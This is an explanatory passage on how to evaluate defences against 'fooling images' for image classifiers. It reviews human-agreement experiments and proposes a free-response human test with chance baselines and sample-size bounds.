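With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on only two images counted as above chance. People would score 45% on this measure even if they were blindfolded. In the two 48-label experiments, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on half or more of the images. On average, the network's label was the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

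Zhou and Firestone showed that the images contain information about their labels. With 48 choices, the network's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of images, compared with 10.4% by chance. The rate was above chance even for the evolved static, perhaps because some of these images have a faint shape near the centre. Participants saw five photographs of each class in that task, which would have helped them notice matching colours.

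Dujmović and colleagues' experiments suggest that people mostly used such superficial clues. Agreement with the network was 49.8% when the alternative labels were random, but 28.5% when the alternatives shared an image's obvious features. The network chose from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. In another experiment, the researchers selected the most and least representative of five evolved images for each of ten classes. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most representative images and significantly below chance on the least representative. A tester who picks images by hand can therefore find either agreement or disagreement.

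It is better to test a defence by asking people what they see in the images, without giving them a list of classes to choose from. A tester should take a random sample of the images that got past the defence, mix them with photographs and ordinary static, and let people answer freely or say "nothing I recognise". The photographs show whether people are paying attention, and the static shows how often they guess. If 20 people look at an image and none of them names the network's class, the share of people who would name it is below about 14% at 95% confidence. With 60 people, it is below about 5%.

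Some images will still fall in between, such as JEM's image with recognisable parts of a car. Whether they count as fooling images depends on how recognisable the tester requires an object to be, so a report should give the success rate both with and without them. If a defence looks strong only when every vague hint of a car counts as recognisable, it has probably made fooling images look more like their classes without getting rid of them.
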